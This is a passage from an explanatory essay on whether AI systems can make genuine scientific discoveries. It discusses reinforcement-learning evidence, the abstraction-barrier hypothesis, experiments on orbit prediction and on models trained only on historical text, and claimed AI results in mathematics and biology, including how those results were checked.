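| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Training concentrated on hard problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only three problems, because the model solved 19 of the competition's 30 problems instead of 16. Better evidence comes from tracking individual problems. Even under standard training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it became unable to solve a larger number, so the average hid the gains. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, though. If its chance of success on each attempt were one in a thousand, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

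Other results are mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a billion-parameter model through its training on school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, partly because sound and faulty reasoning were no easier to tell apart from its internal activity after training. This is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems it could already solve, but less so for those it solved only after training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for several models, but these models had guidance from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already accepted that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger one.

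*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing skills more reliable can itself create new abilities. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete it about once in 56 million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. The model can now solve a problem that was out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

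## Whether a model can form concepts that its data lack

A model can achieve a lot by combining known steps more reliably, but some scientific advances needed an idea that nobody had yet. The *abstraction barrier* is the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human products can't form basic concepts that people haven't already formed. Genewein and colleagues list it among seven possible obstacles to superintelligence and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind.

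Genewein and colleagues illustrate the proposed barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models have these concepts because their training text contains them. If the barrier is real, the models' rising test scores show mastery of what people already know, and the models may exceed people only in speed and memory.

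General relativity is too hard a test, because nobody reasoned straight to it from pre-Newtonian science either. Getting there took more than two centuries, new instruments and the work of thousands of people. A fairer test would be the next step, from Kepler and Galileo to Newton. If a model made that step, a sceptic could say that it had only combined existing ideas. But a sceptic could say much the same about Newton, because Kepler had already written about a force from the Sun that weakens with distance, and Pierre de Fermat had a method for finding tangents to curves before Newton was born.

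### Two premises

One of two reasons Genewein and colleagues give for expecting a barrier is that current models have no mechanism for discovering concepts such as force or causality from scratch. Better methods could make this claim false.

The other argument, from Lerchner's (2026) paper on consciousness, *The Abstraction Fallacy*, is that computation alone can never discover a basic concept, because an experiencing agent has to connect symbols to physical reality. Lerchner argues that symbolic computation is a description that depends on whoever maps physical states to symbols, rather than a physical process in its own right. For example, 0.9 volts counts as a 1 in a chip only because engineers decided it would. He concludes that an experiencing agent must first divide continuous physics into meaningful states.

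*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop, 2026) traces these claims to earlier thinkers, including Alfred Korzybski, who distinguished a map from its territory, and John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for understanding. *Computation Enables Action*, a LessWrong reply to Lerchner, argues that it is absurd to call machine consciousness impossible, because biological brains are not magical.

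Lerchner's conclusion about concepts needs another premise, even if he is right about consciousness. A machine could sort measurements in a way nobody had thought of, and people could learn a new concept by studying the result, even if, as Lerchner could say, the machine never had the concept itself.

The two premises also call for different remedies. Genewein and colleagues suggest that interactive learning and reinforcement learning might overcome the barrier, which makes sense if the problem is how models learn today. But if computation can't discover concepts without conscious experience, giving a machine a robot arm and a camera won't help unless it also becomes conscious.

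### The orbit experiment

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts planets' positions, as Kepler could, also learns Newton's explanation of why they move that way. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

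They then trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. A network that already represented something like Newton's law should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues also used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different nonsensical law each time, such as a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they applied the same program to predictions from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

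A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the training data contained very little information about that mass, which the formula includes. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by showing the network the true force at two points on each test orbit. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it still got the law wrong.

The network probably failed because predicting positions didn't require forces. The researchers found something similar when they had networks trained on moves from the board game Othello reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. The networks had kept roughly the information needed to predict the next move.

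Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the force task to the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, but the force values weren't labelled as forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor too, even though Newton's law was certainly in their training data. They failed to apply a concept they already had, so failing this kind of test isn't good evidence that a model can't form a concept.

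### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a similar network to represent forces by changing how it learned. Vafa's network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training data so that it would learn to recover from small errors.

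These changes improved the predictions, but the network still didn't represent forces precisely. That took a third change, which was to let it see only the last two positions. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms repeat the planet's last step, and the third corrects it using the acceleration $\vec a_t$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that is given only two positions has to compute this correction, while one that is given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues measured how precisely they could read each kind of quantity from the network's internal activity, again using $R^2$.

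| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

This is a small counterexample to the claim that current models can't discover force from scratch. The data didn't include forces, yet the two-position network computed something very close to one. But the researchers had helped it a lot. They chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation, and they recognised the force inside the network because they knew what to look for. All their planets also orbited a sun of the same mass, which made the force easier to work out.

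The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because noise affected it less. So training that rewards only accurate prediction may favour Kepler's description over Newton's explanation, even when the network could learn either.

### Models trained only on old text

A more direct test would be to train a language model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

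*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date doesn't reliably remove that knowledge. Researchers have therefore begun training models on old documents. One of the largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. According to its developers' announcement, *Introducing talkie*, it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages, because those tools can insert modern facts into old text.

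TypewriterLM has an earlier cut-off, in 1913. To look for leaks, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how well the model predicts descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models predict events after their cut-off less well, as expected if they haven't read about those events. But a correct answer about an earlier event can still come from a leaked modern account of it. Even one modern preface that explains relativity could spoil a test of discovery.

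Nobody seems to have reported that any of these models has worked out a major later theory. This is weak evidence about the barrier, because the models are small. Talkie was trained on about a fiftieth of the 13 trillion tokens used for the language models of early 2024. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the collection might grow to more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model on a par with GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was poor at physics even though its training data covered modern physics.

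The pre-Newtonian version is less feasible because transcribed English books from before 1700 contain perhaps one or two billion words, thousands of times less than a modern model's training data. Developers would have to add text in other languages and probably a lot of synthetic text, which could introduce modern ideas.

Hassabis's test is more practical but less relevant to whether a model can form new basic concepts. By 1911 mathematicians had a theory of curved spaces, and Einstein had published his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Deriving general relativity from these ideas would be extraordinary, but a defender of the barrier could say that the model's data already contained the basic concepts.

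Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggests testing models on a recent discovery that they shouldn't know about yet. Such a test could use a full-sized modern model, although recent discoveries as important as relativity are rare.

### Could gradient descent have found general relativity?

Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce its error. In an interview, Patel and Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, discuss whether it could have discovered general relativity. Nielsen's history of special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, shows why an error signal may not be enough.

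In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, a substance that physicists thought carried light. They found none, and popular accounts often present this as the result that led Einstein to special relativity. Nielsen points out that the experiment compared different theories of the ether and ruled out only some. Michelson believed in the ether for the rest of his life. Einstein later said he wasn't sure he had known about the paper when he developed special relativity, and Nielsen thinks it didn't decide his thinking.

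The orbit of Mercury shows the difficulty more exactly. Its closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that the discrepancy would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the exponent is $2+\delta$, a nearly circular orbit turns by about $\pi\delta$ radians per revolution. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, so

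$$\pi \times 1.6\times10^{-7} \times 415 \approx 2.1\times10^{-4}\ \text{radians} \approx 43\ \text{arcseconds}$$

An algorithm that improved Newton's formula by small adjustments would easily find Hall's correction to the exponent. When that correction later failed for the Moon, the algorithm could have made another small adjustment. But no series of small improvements to the exponent leads to Einstein's theory, which replaces the force with curved spacetime.

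Scientists can get past this problem through convictions that go beyond the data, like those Felin and Holweg attribute to the Wright brothers. The writer Ian Leslie gives the example of Michael Faraday, whose Christian belief in an orderly creation led him to expect that apparently separate forces were connected. That expectation guided his work on electromagnetism.

However, gradient descent makes small changes to a network's parameters, and the trained network doesn't have to change theories in small steps. Natural selection also works by small changes, and it produced a brain that discovered relativity. A trained model can write down a theory completely unlike the previous one and work out its predictions. Hall's example therefore counts against using gradient descent to search for theories directly, but it doesn't show that gradient descent can't produce a system that searches for them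 well.

### Zenil's test

The computer scientist Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues have tried to measure abstraction without relying on human knowledge. Their test, SuperARC, generates problems of varying Kolmogorov complexity. Zenil says in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that the test covers abstraction, predicting short sequences, and inverse problems (working back from data to whatever produced them).

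Zenil treats compression as a sign of understanding. A program that lists the first thousand square numbers is long, while one that multiplies each whole number by itself is short and also gives the next square correctly. He sees the history of science as the same process, in which people replaced long tables of planetary positions with short laws.

Zenil and his colleagues found that newer versions of language models did worse than older ones. He thinks developers are tuning models to look intelligent on tests designed around people.

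This is a reason to distrust the usual benchmarks, but it isn't much evidence for an abstraction barrier. If older models did better, the newer ones' scores reflect how developers trained them rather than a fixed limit. Zenil also defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction, so models could fall far short of his ideal and still form some new concepts. He has also become more optimistic about neural networks, and now thinks that language models compress a model of the world and can do some very basic abstract reasoning, though he still expects further progress to require better compression.

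### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that a machine can form concepts people lack comes from AlphaZero, which taught itself chess without any human games. In 2023 Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues published a method for extracting such concepts from it:

1. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected.
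2. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from example positions, since those were more likely to be teachable.
3. They discarded patterns that they could account for equally well using human games.
4. They gave chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts to four leading grandmasters.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that used the same concepts, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. There were only four players, and some of the improvement could be due to practice or luck, but the result suggests that the network had found ideas that experts didn't already use and could learn.

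This counts against the premise that computation alone can't discover concepts, because AlphaZero presumably has no experiences and nobody taught it these ideas. Lerchner could reply that people supplied the rules and that the ideas became concepts only when the grandmasters understood them. But if so, the premise no longer limits what people can learn from machines.

AlphaZero doesn't refute the barrier itself, which concerns systems trained mainly on human products. Its success at chess may also not carry over to science. AlphaZero was given the pieces, their positions and the legal moves from the start. Physicists had to work out that mass and acceleration were worth measuring, while colour and smell were irrelevant to how things fall. AlphaZero could also play millions of games against itself, each with a clear result. It may take decades to learn whether a scientific concept is useful,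 and many of the experiments that test it can't run faster than the physical processes they study.

### What would settle it

A clear success would refute the barrier for the kind of system that achieved it. For example, a model trained only on text and measurements from before 1600 might introduce a quantity like force and use it to explain both falling objects and the orbits of planets. Researchers would have to rule out leaks and show that they hadn't built the answer into the design, as Liu and colleagues partly did. A concept that nobody has today would be even more convincing, if scientists found it useful for problems it wasn't invented to solve.

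No single failure could confirm the barrier, because the model might be too weak. A better experiment would take two copies of the same historical model and give one of them a short definition of the missing concept. If only that copy could then derive the later theory, the missing concept would be the obstacle. If this kept happening as the models got larger and had more data and time, it would be strong evidence for the barrier in systems trained this way.

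Experiments of this kind can't confirm the premise about experience, since another training method might succeed where the tested one failed. They could count against it, but only if its supporters say beforehand what a machine without experience should be unable to do. Otherwise supporters could attribute any success to the people who wrote the training text, designed the network or interpreted the result.

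## What AI systems have discovered so far

The arguments against machine discovery imply predictions, and since 2023 there have been results to compare them with. For each result, it matters who chose the problem, what the system did, who or what checked the answer, and what people added.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, finds mathematical objects by writing short programs that build them. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest one has 20 cards. A version of the game with eight features would have 6,561 cards, and nobody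 knows the size of its largest cap set.

FunSearch works in a loop:

1. Researchers write a simple starting program and a way of scoring it. For cap sets, the starting program adds cards one at a time in order of priority and skips any card that would complete a set. Its score is the number of cards it collects.
2. FunSearch takes a few high-scoring programs from its store and asks a language model to write a better one. For cap sets, the model rewrites only the part that decides the priorities.
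3. A computer runs the new program and scores it.
4. FunSearch throws away programs that fail, keeps the rest, and returns to step 2.

After a very large number of attempts, one program built a cap set of 512 cards in the eight-feature game, beating the previous record of 496. A computer can check the result by looking at every group of three cards. The researchers also learned from reading a program that solved a related problem. They noticed a symmetry in it, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result.

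AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor from May 2025, uses the same loop with stronger models and can rewrite much longer programs. Its most famous result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the algebra.

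DeepMind was careful to call this the first improvement on Strassen "in this setting". Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, but it assumes that $a \times b = b \times a$, which is not generally true when $a$ and $b$ are themselves matrices. Winograd's method therefore can't be used to split a large matrix into blocks and then split those blocks again. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't need the assumption, so it can be applied repeatedly in this way. With ten rounds of splitting, on matrices with about a million rows, it takes about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

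DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Genewein and colleagues mention that it has also improved circuits in production chips. But AlphaEvolve works only if a computer can score every candidate quickly, and most open questions in mathematics require a proof, which is hard to score until complete.

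### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left questions of every level of difficulty, so they became a popular test for language models. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues about 1,000 of them on a website. Mathematicians had solved about 380 by September 2025, according to The Decoder, and in early 2026 people and AI, working separately or together, solved roughly 50 more. Several of the solutions were no more difficult than a challenging homework exercise.

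The first big claim, that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, was wrong. OpenAI executives announced it in October 2025. The model had found solutions already in the literature, and Bloom called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026).

Problem 1196 is the one that the amateur Price solved with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, before Lichtman and Tao simplified the proof. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes are an example. Erdős and two colleagues asked in the 1960s whether, for any primitive set $A$ whose members are all very large, the sum

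$$\sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a}$$

can be at most slightly more than 1. The answer is yes, and the idea behind the proof is simple enough to outline:

1. Start at an enormous number and repeatedly divide it by a prime power, chosen at random. From $n$, the chance of dividing by a power of the prime $p$ is $\log p / \log n$ for each power that divides $n$. From 12, for example, the walk divides by 2 or by 4 with a probability of 28% each, and by 3 with a probability of 44%.
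2. Every number the walk reaches divides all the numbers before it. No member of a primitive set divides another, so the walk can visit at most one of them.
3. With a suitable choice of starting point, the walk visits a large number $a$ with a probability of about $1/(a \log a)$.
4. The sum is therefore about the probability that the walk visits some member of the set, and no probability exceeds 1.

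The probabilities in step 1 add up to 1 because of an identity more than a century old, but specialists had apparently not applied it to this question.

A harder case followed on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among $n$ points on a plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number grows barely faster than $n$, and more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta$ above zero. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs exceeds $n^{1+\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. Bloom, who had criticised the claim of the previous October, verified the refutation.

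Lists of successes leave out the failures. AI solved only 2 of 68 Erdős problems in a fixed-budget run by Epoch AI.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity, and $f$ is any outside force that pushes it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements:

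- **A.** In infinite space with no outside force, a smooth flow always stays smooth.
- **B.** The same holds in a space that repeats periodically.
- **C.** In infinite space, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.
- **D.** The same happens in a space that repeats periodically.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) claims to prove C and D. In its proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The fluid forms a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, although its total energy stays finite. A and C could both be true, because A only covers fluids with no external force. OpenAI's result therefore meets the official terms but doesn't settle whether a fluid's speed can become infinite without such a force.

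OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the institute's problems. They gave different versions of it to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. It wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books.

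The agents built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already developed a way to construct a singularity from an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved flow. Their layers added up to a force that wasn't smooth, and the missing step was to make it smooth, as the Clay Institute's terms require. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

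The rumour came from work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had used several AI models on closely related problems. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from seeing this work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

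On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. This would be the stronger result if correct. But the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

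The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers thin out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula that Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out gives about 78,627, as Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes. Mathematicians want to know how wrong the formula can be. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this to the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is

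$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

He extended the function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. He hypothesized that all the other points have a real part of ½. If so, the error in the formula for the number of primes below $x$ grows hardly faster than $\sqrt{x}$. When $x$ is one million, the hypothesis implies an error below 550, and the actual error is 129.

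AI reached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August a member of Anthropic's staff told Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic it raised the proven share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros with a real part of ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%. At the time, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and the full proof came six weeks later.

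Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them may make no sense. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, needed an expert to guide the AI. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, which one team has reportedly compressed to about 76,000.

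In March 2026 Tao had said that mathematicians prized such problems because solving one would take either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Nobody knows yet whether the proof contains either. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof used many ideas people had toyed with, while this one seemed at first glance to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much was new theory and how much was existing technique.

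### The October manuscripts

OpenAI's weaker result on the zeta function was one of 722 manuscripts it published on 6 October. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the answers it considered significant. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, or about one family for every eleven problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most ambitious claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Such a proof would show that, unless P equals NP, computers can't even approximate the answers to some problems efficiently.

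Most results followed one fixed procedure and needed about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The zeta result and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture were exceptions, and people edited the write-up of the zeta result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it did not publish the prompts. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this account as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

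Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

### What a Lean check covers

The proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs, including those written by a language model. People still have to check that the code states the intended theorem, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different one.

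The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with this for Alpöge's proof within a day. They used a definition of the hypothesis that experts had already examined, from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Lean has had bugs, but separately written checkers are unlikely to share one. The volunteers certified the original hypothesis. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, a log kept by Sutherland also covers Alpöge's extension of it to the related Dirichlet functions.

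OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has had less scrutiny. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, translated it into Lean in 17 hours. The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News in September that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

A claimed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture also comes with a Lean version. The conjecture is about algorithms that look up entries in a long input, using as few look-ups as possible. Quantum computers sometimes need exponentially fewer look-ups than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a quantum algorithm makes $T$ look-ups, an ordinary one can approximate its answers on most inputs with a number of look-ups that grows only as a fixed power of $T$. A proof would mean that large quantum advantages of this kind need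 inputs with special structure. Genewein and colleagues include the proof in a list of recent AI achievements but describe it only as proposed.

The table shows how far people and computers had checked each result by early December 2026.

| Result | State of checking |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | formally verified by outsiders, but nobody understands the whole proof |
| Erdős problem 1196 | experts checked and simplified the proof |
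| Unit distance conjecture | mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the refutation |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean accepted OpenAI's own formal version |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | proposed proof with a Lean version |
| October manuscripts | many have Lean versions, others are only claims |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | only a claim so far |

The October result, that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, follows from the Riemann hypothesis. The November proof of the hypothesis therefore guarantees that the October result is true even if the October proof has a mistake.

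### Discoveries in biology

Experiments in biology are slower than proof checkers, and their results are easier to dispute. In Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, a scientist sets a goal, and some AI agents write hypotheses for it while others criticise them. Further agents compare the hypotheses in pairs, score them with the Elo rating system used in chess, and refine the winners. The ratings come from the AI's own judgement, so a high rating doesn't show that a hypothesis is true.

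In one test, the co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose which suggestions to pursue, and several of the drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. This is a useful first step, but most drugs that work on cells in a dish never become treatments.

Another test came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His group had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. The DNA travels inside a virus-like shell, and the group had discovered that it uses tails from many different viruses, which lets it enter many kinds of cell. They hadn't yet published this, but the co-scientist proposed the same explanation within two days. Penadés later told New Scientist that the pieces had all been published separately and the system had put them together.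 The idea was new to the system, but the group had already had it, so in Boden's terms it was P-creative and not H-creative. It was also an explanation, which some sceptics say a statistical model can't produce.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. Credit for this discovery is harder to divide, because a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times described the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group's account is right, Claude began with information that wasn't public, and no one can judge its contribution without knowing exactly what that information was.

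### Research that didn't hold up

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. The study covers only two cases, and authors may be hard on work that departs from their own. Still, the models were recent, and they were tested in a field where AI companies report large gains from AI.

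In an earlier study, experts rated AI's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In 2025, Chenglei Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the papers. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on several measures.

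The ideas came from a 2024 model, so we can infer little about current AI from the size of the gap. But the experiment shows why ratings of untested ideas are weak evidence of discovery. An idea can look original because nobody has yet found out why it doesn't work.

### Four replies from the sceptics

**People chose the problems** in nearly every case here, but much human work also starts from someone else's question. Edmond Halley's question about planetary orbits led Newton to write the *Principia*, and doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor. They still get credit for their discoveries. The amount of help people gave the AI systems beyond the question also varies. When GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a fifty-year-old problem about networks, OpenAI's main contribution was to tell it not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just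 proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

AI systems do set smaller problems for themselves. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records one Claude agent's work on the zeta function in August. Another copy of Claude had given the agent an idea to develop. The agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. This is much less than deciding which questions a field should ask. Deutsch considers choosing motivations central to human thinking, and no result so far shows that AI can do it well. But an answer can be new knowledge no matter who asked the question.

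A stronger version of this objection is that if companies try thousands of problems and announce the ones their models solve, the successes may be problems that happened to be easy for AI. Epoch's 2 out of 68 suggests that this selection matters. But selection is a weak explanation of the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's point that people had for decades named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

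An AI system's result can still be a discovery if an outside verifier selected it. Scientists also rely on experiments, referees and colleagues to find their mistakes, so excluding such results would exclude most of science. These outside checks can fail. Mathematicians took a long time to find one object that Alpöge recently described, perhaps because an influential 1996 paper said that it couldn't exist. They now think the paper was wrong, according to Quanta Magazine.

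A verifier also helps only if some of the candidates are worth selecting, and random code would almost never contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Problem 1196 involved no automatic selection. Price sent one prompt, and people checked the response.

The objection is much stronger as a claim about where AI will succeed. The most impressive results come from mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable, while the agents in Kirgis's study failed at research whose value people had to judge. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

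**The results recombine known methods.** The Navier–Stokes proof draws heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the proof of problem 1196 uses an old identity. Human proofs also build on earlier work. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2003, followed a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun twenty years earlier, yet few people would say that Perelman created no knowledge. Perelman turned down the Clay Institute's million dollars, saying that Hamilton deserved equal credit.

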